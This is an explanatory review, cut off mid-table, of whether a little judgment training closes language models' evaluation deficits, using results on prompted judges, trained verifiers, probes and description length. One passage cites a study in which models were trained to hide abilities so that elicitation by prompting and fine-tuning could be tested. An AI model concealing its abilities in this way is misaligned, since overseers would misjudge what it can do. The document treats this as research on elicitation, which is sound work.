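# Whether a little judgment training closes language models' evaluation deficits

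## The evaluation deficit and the out-of-distribution explanation

Large language models produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. People use them to answer questions and, increasingly, to judge answers written by a person or another model, such as when they grade benchmark results, filter training data or check a proof. Judging has been harder than answering for many models, even though it looks easier.

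In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when the prompt read "7+8=15, True or False" it responded "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported this case in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* and measured how common such contradictions were. They had a model produce an answer, asked the same model to check it, and counted how often the two outputs agreed. Because a model that approved every answer would otherwise score perfectly, they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer or shuffled the order of two options. The two outputs of GPT-4, a state-of-the-art model at the time, agreed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

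A model has an *evaluation deficit* when it judges answers less accurately than its skill at producing answers to the same tasks would suggest. If a question has a single right answer, a model can judge a proposed answer by solving the question itself and comparing. The verdict is right whenever the model's own answer is right, and may be right by luck when its own answer is wrong. So a model that solves 88% of a set of questions ought to judge answers to them correctly at least 88% of the time. Summaries and proofs don't allow researchers to calculate this minimum, so they need another basis for comparison, usually people.

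One explanation of the deficit is that the model can already judge answers but is rarely trained to give verdicts. If so, a small amount of *judgment training* (any training whose target is a verdict, score or critique of a given answer) should close most of the gap.

### How the pattern got its name

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, used people as the yardstick. Their hypothesis concerns a human who is exactly as good as the model at generating responses to some task *t*:

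g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here *g* is performance at generating, *u* is performance at understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. The claim is relative to humans, so a model could select answers better than it writes them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as a human who writes equally well would select better still.

They tested understanding in two ways. In the "selective" test, a model had to pick the right answer from a list of candidates, for a task it could also answer freely. In the "interrogative" test, it had to answer questions about text it had generated. On 10 of 13 language datasets, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat humans at generating but trailed them at selecting. Both models did so on 7. The gap widened when the wrong candidates were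 harder to rule out. On XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong ones were far off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

The matched human in this design is something of a composite. For the human generation score, crowd workers rated the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written. For the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed near-perfect human performance instead of measuring it.

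In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions that it can solve. In December 2023 they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and a smaller open model, Vicuna-13b, 905 trivia questions with known short answers, and marked every response by hand. Each of the three larger models then graded the other models' answers, using a rubric it had written itself and without seeing the reference answers.

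| Judge | Own answers correct | Accuracy judging the two other large models | Accuracy judging Vicuna-13b | Average judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 and 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fall below the solve-and-compare floor, while PaLM-2 does not. Almost all of the shortfall comes from judging Vicuna's answers. Vicuna often added new trivia questions to its answers, and the judges labelled these answers inconsistently. GPT-4 judged tidy answers about as well as it solved the questions itself, so the overall deficit is partly due to messy input.

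A narrower comparison, limited to questions that the judge had itself answered correctly, is harder to explain away. The judge's verdicts on these questions should have been right nearly every time. Oh and colleagues report that 80 to 90% were right, while their printed counts, pooled over the models being judged, give 77 to 79%. GPT-4 did not mark 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct. Conversely, judges often accepted right answers to questions that they had got wrong, which could reflect leniency or factual knowledge that they show only when they see the answer.

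Both papers describe models from 2023, so their numbers are weak evidence of how well a current system judges. The pattern they named and the question of what causes it have lasted.

### What a model practises in training

The first and longest stage of training is next-word prediction. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. A second stage, instruction tuning, turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it in the same way on requests paired with good responses.

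Neither pretraining nor instruction tuning involves much judging. The internet contains marked homework, code reviews and forum replies that explain why an answer is wrong, but it probably contains far more plain answers. Answers make up even more of instruction data, because the people who write it want examples of good responses, and a good response to most requests is an answer. West and colleagues also suspected that training was the cause, because its objective explicitly rewards reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. They did not test the idea.

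*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that a neural network trained on next-word prediction is a statistical system, so it should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones even when the two are equally complex. For example, it should be worse at sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, suggests that the effect has shrunk but not vanished. o1 scored 100% on a common variant of an acronym task and 99.9% on a rare one, and the difference reappeared only on harder material, such as a rare cipher with improbable text.

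The frequency of correction markers, words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", is a rough proxy for how rare verdicts are. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted these markers in public datasets for the later stages of training. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none and an example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two large datasets built from the output of reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

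Tsui also showed that models can fail to use an ability they haven't practised. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished response, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, success was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own response. Fine-tuning on 5,306 worked corrections shrank this "blind spot" by 76.0%, while appending the single word "Wait", without any training, shrank it by 89.3%.

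That result clearly demonstrates a dormant ability, but it only indirectly supports the idea that models judge poorly because judging is unfamiliar. The models did comparatively well when the error came from outside, which is the condition that resembles judging. They did not routinely stop to correct their own output. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a similar split for QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, which flagged its own flawed reasoning in 17.3% of trials and another model's in 44.1%, a higher but still poor rate.

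### Three explanations and their predictions

The *out-of-distribution explanation* holds that models have the ability to judge but do it badly because giving verdicts is rare in their training (outside the "distribution" of text they learned from). They have a *format deficit*, in which the model fails to give a usable verdict, or fails to use what it already knows when a prompt asks for one. If so, a few hundred or a few thousand examples of judgment training should bring most of the available gain, and performance should then level off near what the model's solving skill implies. The gain should also carry over to subjects absent from the training examples, since the model learned the form of the task. A better prompt should recover part of the gain without any training.

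A *knowledge deficit* is a failure to judge because the model lacks the facts or methods needed to decide the question. A model that has never learned who directed a particular western cannot tell whether "John Ford" is the right answer, however much it has practised judging answers. Judgment training might teach it the facts in the training examples, but should help little with new questions that depend on other facts. Giving the model a reference answer should help immediately.

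A *capacity deficit* persists after training because the model is too small or cannot reason far enough to follow the answer it is judging. Its performance should improve early in training, then plateau well below the expected level. A larger model or more reasoning before the verdict would raise that plateau, but more examples of the same kind would not.

These explanations can all be true of one model on different questions, and a fast gain can have causes other than format. Still, their predictions are distinct enough to look for. A remedy that Li and colleagues tested gives some early evidence. They collected a model's answers and its verdicts on those answers, kept only the pairs that agreed, and trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on those pairs. The training used no human labels, so it supplied no outside facts. After three rounds, average agreement between answering and judging had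 risen from 65% to 94%. Judging accuracy rose much less, by 6.3% according to the abstract, or by about 8.5 points when averaged across the paper's per-task results.

Judging accuracy improved more on arithmetic than on trivia. On arithmetic, where the model could presumably work out the answer, it rose from 74% to 87% after one round, then slipped to 83% by the third. On trivia it rose from 65% to 70% over all three rounds. This is roughly what one would expect if format caused most of the arithmetic failures and missing knowledge caused most of the trivia failures, though the results come from one old model with a filter it made itself.

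### Training methods and measures

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on next-word prediction again, this time using curated prompts paired with the desired outputs. For judgment training, the prompt contains a question and an answer, and the output is a verdict, perhaps preceded by written reasoning. Experimenters often use a variant called LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Tsui used LoRA, as did Li and colleagues.

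*Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* trains a model without giving it outputs to imitate. The model writes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one against something it can verify, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The program checks the final answer if the task is to solve a problem, or whether the verdict matches a known label if the task is to judge. In its basic form, the scoring ignores the model's reasoning, so a model can earn full reward for a correct result reached through bad reasoning.

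The lightest method trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it reads. The simplest version, often called a linear probe, computes p(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where *h* is the activation vector and σ maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model, so a probe cannot add knowledge to the model. If the probe judges well, the relevant information was already in the activations.

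A *prompted judge* is a model that has had no further training for evaluation. A *verifier* decides whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. A discriminative verifier outputs only a number, through an added classification output. A generative verifier writes its verdict as text, often after a *verification chain* of reasoning. A *critic* describes what is wrong with an answer.

Evaluation accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true labels, and it can flatter a judge badly. If *θ* is the share of answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *α* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

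accuracy = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − α)

A judge that accepts every answer has *s* = *α* = 1, so its accuracy equals *θ*. If the model it judges is right 87% of the time, the judge scores 87%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of *s* and 1 − *α*, is only 50%.

Many verifier experiments instead report the gain from *Best-of-N*, which means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. If each sample is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 0.3 and N = 8, a perfect verifier would therefore raise accuracy from 30% to 94% without any improvement in the model that writes the answers. Real gains are smaller, partly because for some questions every sample is wrong.

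Best-of-N gains don't always track evaluation accuracy, because Best-of-N depends only on how a verifier ranks the answers to the same question. A verifier that passes every answer but scores the right ones slightly higher has a balanced accuracy of 50%, yet it picks a right answer whenever there is one. A verifier that can tell easy questions from hard ones may classify well overall without improving selection at all. A Best-of-N gain is therefore weak evidence about an evaluation deficit unless accuracy is reported with it.

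### How well current models judge from a prompt alone

Prompted judges are now good at clear-cut cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracies between 93.5% and 98.3% on a subset of near-agreement items for judges including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompt still made some difference on these items, with DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 98.1% with the basic prompt and 93.7% with the longest one.

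Harder questions leave more room for a deficit to show. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, while approving every answer would have scored 80.5%. Sonnet 5 answered 87.3% of the questions correctly itself, so its judging was about three points below the solve-and-compare floor, the minimum accuracy it would get by solving each question and comparing answers. Even this small deficit is uncertain, because the 87.3% excludes 439 questions on which Sonnet 5 gave no usable output. Counting those as wrong lowers its solving score to 82.5%, below its judging score. The weakness is clearer on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. There, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of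 wrong ones.

Models' ranking as judges also does not simply follow their ranking as writers. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of judges on multi-turn conversations, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.7 below Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model in the same family.

The best prompting evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation comes from proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested judges on Olympiad-level proofs with human grades. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models erred mostly by accepting flawed proofs, either repeating the faulty step or supplying the missing argument without saying so. An automated search then produced prompts to counter these habits. One tells the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair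 was substantial. Using twelve such prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, found the real error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs.

A strict enough prompt rejects good proofs as well as bad ones, so Naik and colleagues combined twelve calls by vote, accepting a proof when at least eight approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three datasets, on a par with the frontier models, without changing any weights. However, the search used 200 graded proofs to tune its prompts and 400 more to pick the winner, about as much supervision as a small round of judgment training would use. Exact grading also remains out of reach. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), most frontier models came close to the human mark, but even the strongest seldom matched it exactly.

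The largest deficit in current models appears when the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct solutions to mathematics problems while keeping the final answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the problem, or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the models graded the damaged solutions with instructions and six worked examples, GPT-5 caught 51.6% and Fable 5, the best of them, caught 83.4%.

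The same study had 195 people do an easier version of the task. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions, so Fable 5 does better than people, and its deficit is relative to its own solving ability. Some of the deficit may also reflect disagreement about what counts as an acceptable solution. People were near chance on solutions with a deleted step, which many teachers would give full marks.

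But the main cause seems to be solve-and-compare, which works on ordinary questions but fails on these because they were designed to defeat it. Sun and colleagues took solutions that had fooled four open models and replaced each model's internal activations at the final answer with those from a version of the solution whose answer was off by one. The model's verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, although the flawed reasoning had not changed.

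If the out-of-distribution explanation were right and the trouble were only one of format, the model should still represent the flaw internally, and a probe should be able to detect it. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on solutions the model had graded correctly scored 89% on held-out cases of the same kind, but below 50% on flawed solutions it had wrongly accepted. That drop alone is weak evidence, because the truth and the model's verdict always matched in the training cases, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict. A second probe provides stronger evidence, since its training included wrongly accepted solutions and it still scored near chance on them. When the model finished reading, it did not represent the flaw in a form that a linear classifier could detect.

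Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers causes this error, but they did not test that explanation. They did test process reward models, which developers train specifically to score each step of a solution, and those failed on the damaged solutions in much the same way. Practice at judging steps was not enough by itself to fix the error, and what the practice rewards may matter more than the amount of practice.

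## What a fast or slow gain can prove

If brief judgment training closes a model's evaluation deficit, the model may already have had the ability and struggled only with the format.

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use. Supporters point out that 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. Critics reply that many tasks need far more training before performance levels off, so the hypothesis is at best incomplete. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of this dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Both sides infer what a model already knew from how quickly it learned, and either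 inference can be wrong.

### The share of gap closed

The *share of gap closed* after training on *n* examples is

C(n) = (Aₙ − A₀) / (A_ref − A₀)

where A₀ is the accuracy of the prompted judge, Aₙ is its accuracy after training, and A_ref is a reference level. C(n) is 0 when training achieves nothing and 1 when the judge reaches the reference. The trouble is that the experimenter has to choose A_ref. Take an invented judge that scores 60% before training and 75% after 1,000 examples:

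| Reference level | A_ref | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model after training on every available judgment | 77% | 88% |
| The model's own solving score | 85% | 60% |
| A stronger prompted judge | 90% | 50% |
| Perfect verdicts | 100% | 38% |

The same 15-point gain can look like near-complete success or a modest start, depending on the reference score it is compared with. The solving score fits the definition of an evaluation deficit best. If the reference is a fully trained judge's score, C(n) measures only how quickly training levels off. It would be high even for a model with a severe capacity deficit, because such a model reaches its low plateau early. If the reference is a perfect score, C(n) is too low, because practice with the format won't help a model judge questions that are beyond it.

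Judgment training may also change how well the model solves problems, so experimenters should measure solving again afterwards. C(n) is also noisy when the deficit is small. A judge that is right 85% of the time on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. For a three-point deficit, like the one Choi and colleagues' figures implied for Claude Sonnet 5, an error of that size would move C(n) by more than a third.

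*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families.

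A hundred 32-bit numbers take up 400 bytes. That is far too little to hold a body of facts, so most of what produced the first half of the gain must already have been in the model. But the gain is measured against a fully fine-tuned model, so a 95% share doesn't rule out a remaining deficit. A model fresh from pretraining can also fail a task because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and some of the rapid recovery may be the model learning that form.

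### Usable verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge that rambles until it runs out of space, or ends with "it depends", usually counts as wrong. (This is a practical problem, as the later case of a verifier trained on a thousand verification chains will show.) Overall accuracy is then a product:

accuracy = u × a

Here *u* is the share of answers that get a usable verdict, and *a* is the share of usable verdicts that are correct.

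In another invented example, 70% of a judge's verdicts are usable before training and 50% of all its verdicts are correct, so *a* = 50/70 = 71.4%. After training, 98% are usable and 71.5% of all verdicts are correct, so *a* = 73.0%. If training had changed only *u*, accuracy would have risen to 0.98 × 71.4% = 70.0%. About 20 points of the 21.5-point gain therefore come from usability and 1.5 from better judging.

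This split assumes that the answers without a usable verdict were no harder to judge than the rest, but they probably were harder, since a model is more likely to run out of space on a long proof than on an easy sum. If the untrained judge, when forced to choose, would have been right on only half of them, then giving usable verdicts would alone have added 28 × 0.5 = 14 points, and better judging would account for the other 7.5.

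Experimenters can avoid this bias by forcing a verdict on every item, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" where the verdict belongs. Even so, *u* captures only the cruder part of a format deficit. A model may also give a clear verdict without using what it knows, and fixing that would raise *a*, just as new knowledge would.

### How much the labels taught

*Description length* measures how much a model learns from labels by adding up the surprisal of each new label, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label beforehand. A label given a probability of one half adds one bit, and one given 99% adds about 0.014 bits. Voita and Titov applied the idea to probes in 2020, and *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) adopted their method because final performance alone ignores how hard the information was to extract.

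Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed the idea into a way of telling whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches one. The model predicts the first label, trains on it, predicts the second, trains on that, and so on. They add up the surprise and subtract what the finished model would still pay on the same number of new examples:

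EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on *i* − 1 examples, and L_test is the final model's average surprisal on unseen examples. The result, *excess description length*, estimates how many bits of information from the labels improved the model's predictions on new cases.

For example, two judges might both start by guessing, at one bit per verdict, and finish at 0.3 bits per verdict after 1,000 examples. One guesses for 20 examples and then jumps to its final level, for an excess of 20 × 0.7 = 14 bits. The other improves steadily over 800 examples, for an excess of about 800 × 0.35 = 280 bits. Someone who tested the judges only before and after training would find no difference between them.

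Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain what the number means. Random labels give an excess of zero however long training lasts, because they contain nothing that helps with new examples. But a single informative label can be enough to identify which of many rules applies. For instance, the expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which. A model that can already give both kinds of answer needs to learn almost nothing else.

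When a task depends on many separate pieces of knowledge and the training examples have to cover each one, progress is slow until most of the pieces have appeared, then speeds up. With *k* equally common pieces, covering them all takes k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) examples on average, or about 225 for 50 pieces.

Models learn a new output format quickly, which produces an early burst of excess unrelated to skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, which for a judge is the word that gives the verdict.

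Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily with more data if the model already has the ability, and to rise at first if the ability is new. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed on a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled what the model knew.

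The tasks they name, such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, mostly involve answering, so expecting the same patterns in judging is an extrapolation. In judgment training, the measure counts only the bits in the labels, but a labelled answer can teach more than its label. For example, a model can learn a fact from the question "Who directed *The Searchers*?", the answer "John Ford" and the verdict "correct", while the measure counts only one bit. So even when the excess is small, training may have taught new knowledge if the test questions depend on the same facts as the training questions.

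Written critiques are even harder to measure. *Requential Coding* points out that coding labels in sequence gives a large total surprise when the data are unpredictable, even if the model learns little. A critic can word the same objection in many ways, so most of that surprise may come from the wording. Subtracting the finished model's surprise should remove the wording's contribution, but the result is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers.

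### How many examples a verifier needs in theory

Learning theory addresses speed by calculating how many labelled solutions are enough to pick out a good verifier. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a learner that chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers. They assume that one candidate is perfect, that training and test solutions come from the same distribution, and that each flawed solution comes with the location of its first error.

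A candidate that is wrong on at least a share ε of solutions has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting *m* random examples by luck. Adding up this risk over all candidates gives a sufficient number of examples:

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits them all has an error of at most ε. If ε and δ are both 5%, about 200 examples are enough to choose among 1,000 candidates, and about 340 are enough for a million.

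A thousandfold increase in the number of candidates requires only about 140 more examples, so fast success with a few hundred labels does not show that the model was already close to the right way of judging. Pretraining presumably still narrows the candidates considerably. If every setting of the weights in a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters counted as a candidate, the formula would give more than a trillion examples. That bound is too loose to reveal much about real training, but it suggests that a model which learns from a few hundred examples starts with far fewer candidates.

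The number of examples needed also depends on how demanding the task is. The bound covers only solutions like those in training, and a model that revises its work in response to the verifier's feedback soon produces different ones. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that, on most problems, accept no flawed solution of any kind. When each problem has a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the same formula holds, as long as the set of possible reasoning steps is finite. When each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to |H| itself. In their worst case, a learner with 250,000 examples cannot reliably pick out a good verifier from a million candidates. This result does not apply to some well-structured sets of candidates. Still, even an able judge may learn slowly because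 the standard is strict.

### Other causes of a fast gain

When a model improves quickly after training on a stronger model's output, the stronger model may have supplied the missing knowledge. A thousand yes-or-no labels carry at most 1,000 bits, but a thousand verification chains from a stronger model can run to hundreds of thousands of words, including facts, theorems and worked checks. Training on few examples can therefore still give a model a lot of information.

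The judge may also have learned surface cues. If the wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer, or come from a weaker model with a recognisable style, a judge can do well without checking anything. Its accuracy will rise just as fast on a test set with the same flaw, but it may fail on other kinds of answer. Excess description length can't detect this because, as Donoway and colleagues state, it does not show how a model came to predict better.

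In other cases, the starting score was too low because the prompt was poor. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the prompts in earlier experiments on true-or-false judgments ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows, so in their training text a separate space tends to come before a number. In their example, "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris", but adding a space at the end leads to "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space from the judging prompts improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and by more when it contained examples with random labels. Training that began from the faulty prompt could have raised the score by correcting for the stray space. The model would already have had the ability, and much of its apparent deficit would have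 come from the prompt.

A model may have an ability even if a good prompt fails to elicit it. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide certain abilities, so the experimenters knew the abilities were present. Prompting recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the best-hidden ones in code generation.

Large models can also learn new things quickly, especially short ones. Suppose a teacher gives no credit for unsimplified fractions. No model can know this rule in advance, but one or two labelled examples might teach it. The model had a small knowledge deficit, but its training curve would look just like the curve for a format deficit.

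Even a small amount of information can include many new facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptation by the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, counting any training data or weight changes the program contains. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of these tasks programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance. That is tiny compared with a model of several gigabytes, but it is enough to hold about 25,000 words of plain text.

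### Why a slow gain is ambiguous too

Slow learning may not mean that a model lacks knowledge or capacity. In the same experiments, strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but getting the most out of the pretrained models typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model holds about a task as the amount by which access to the model shortens the program needed to perform the task. By this definition, a model can hold a lot of information about a task and still need a long program to perform it well. A sceptic could reply that gigabytes of weight changes count as teaching by any ordinary standard, and the definition doesn't settle whether they do.

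Nobody can compute the shortest program, so experimenters can only find an upper limit on its length. A short program that works proves that adaptation needs little information, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one yet. Similarly, training may be slow because the learning rate is low or, as Donoway and colleagues observed, because an adapter such as LoRA has too few trainable parameters for the task.

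Noisy labels have a similar effect. If a random 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, each label carries at most 0.28 bits about the truth instead of one, so a learner needs at least 3.6 times as many labels for the same information. The increase is larger in Balcan and colleagues' guarantee. Once no candidate fits the labels perfectly, 1/ε becomes 1/ε², and the number of examples sufficient for 1,000 candidates rises from about 200 to about 8,500. Even with that many examples, the guarantee is only that the chosen verifier comes within five points of the best candidate.

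Noise in the test labels also lowers the plateau. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. An experimenter could easily mistake that low score for a capacity deficit.

### Controls for a good test

Shrivastava and colleagues ran a control that comes close to isolating the effect of format. They gave Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, a few examples of judgments with random labels. The examples show what a verdict looks like but not which verdicts are right. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 13 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

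With examples in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 61% when the labels were random and reached about 68% when they were correct. The starting score must have been about 51%, barely above guessing, so format accounts for roughly 10 of the 17 points that the examples could add. On comparisons of assistant responses from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of the score with correct labels. In fine-tuning, going from a small set of correct labels to the full set, more than ten times larger, added about another 10 points on both GSM8K and Alpaca. Format matters a lot in these results, but there was still more to learn from the labels after brief training.

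A convincing test of the out-of-distribution explanation needs several controls:

- The untrained judge should get a carefully tuned prompt, with some labelled examples in it. Otherwise the experiment compares good training with bad prompting.
- Experimenters should report the share of usable verdicts separately, and force a verdict on every item so that hard items don't drop out of the comparison.
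- A second training run of the same length should use random labels. Whatever it gains comes from format and familiarity with the material.
- If the training data include written reasoning from a stronger model, another run should use only the labels, or reasoning that the model wrote itself. A large difference between the runs would suggest that the teacher supplied knowledge or methods.
- Each test question should have one right and one wrong answer from the same writer, and some questions should cover subjects and facts absent from training. A judge that sees the answers without the questions should then do little better than chance. If it does much better, the answers contain surface cues.
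- The model's solving score on the same questions, before and after training, should serve as the reference level. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against helps to show how much of any remaining gap is due to missing knowledge.
- Experimenters should check the test labels by hand and repeat the training with several amounts of data and several sizes of model, since one point on a curve can't distinguish a plateau from slow progress.
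- Some of the training should cover material that the model cannot have known, such as the rules of an invented game. If the model learns to judge moves in that game as quickly as it learns to judge school mathematics, then its speed on the mathematics is no evidence that it already had the ability.

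## Small trained verifiers against larger prompted models

Early experiments on judgment training used few of these controls. Two of the experiments instead compared a small model trained to judge with a larger one that was only prompted. If the small model judges better, the larger model's errors are unlikely to come from a lack of capacity, since it should be able to follow any reasoning that the small one can. The format may have been unfamiliar to the larger model, its prompt may have been poor, or the small model may have learned something useful from its training labels.

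This inference assumes that both models are doing the same job. A small verifier may instead have learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test set, while the larger model tried to check the reasoning and failed. The comparison also leaves out how well the small model judged before training, so it can't show what share of that model's gap the training closed.

### Verifiers that needed thousands of problems

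*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) popularised trained verifiers for mathematics. The OpenAI team used GPT-3 models and created GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems. They first fine-tuned a model to solve the problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, a discriminative verifier, in a single pass over these roughly 750,000 solutions to estimate after every token how likely the solution was to be correct. In testing, the solver wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one.

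With all the training data, a 6-billion-parameter solver paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned. The larger model made one attempt at each problem and judged no answers, so the result does not compare two judges. The verifier was scored only on Best-of-N results, and the paper does not report how often its verdicts were right.

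Adding a verifier did not help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that the verifiers memorised answers. All the correct solutions to a training problem end in the same number, so a verifier can recognise them by memorising that number, without checking any arithmetic. Five hundred problems would supply 50,000 labels but only 500 numbers to memorise, and memorising them is easier than learning to recognise sound reasoning. Verifiers that gave a single score at the end of a solution soon overfitted, while those that scored every token were still improving late in training. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, brought the single-score verifiers up to a similar level.

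This slow start is only weak evidence against the out-of-distribution explanation. Memorising could have hidden an ability the models already had. They also had little ability to begin with. After fine-tuning, the 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once, and its verifier also had to score each solution without writing any working. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems to become useful, which fits the idea that training draws on existing skill, though larger models also learn new tasks from fewer examples.

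Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than doing much checking, because a large solver with a small verifier performed much better than a small solver with a large verifier. Results also got worse when the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from more than 400 solutions, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rates highly.

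### Finding the first mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested both the small model and the large one as judges. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, and marked the first mistake in each. The solutions covered five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, ordering items from clues, arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). People found the mistakes easy to spot, and they agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they annotated by hand.

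Tyen and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model, to label each step as right or wrong. They trained it on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every task. A judge scored a point only if it named the exact step where the first mistake occurred, or correctly reported that there was none. Unicorn had three worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers tried three ways of asking it. These are the percentages correct:

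| Held-out task | Trained Otter | Unicorn, whole solution at once | Unicorn, yes or no for each step | Unicorn, reasoning about each step |
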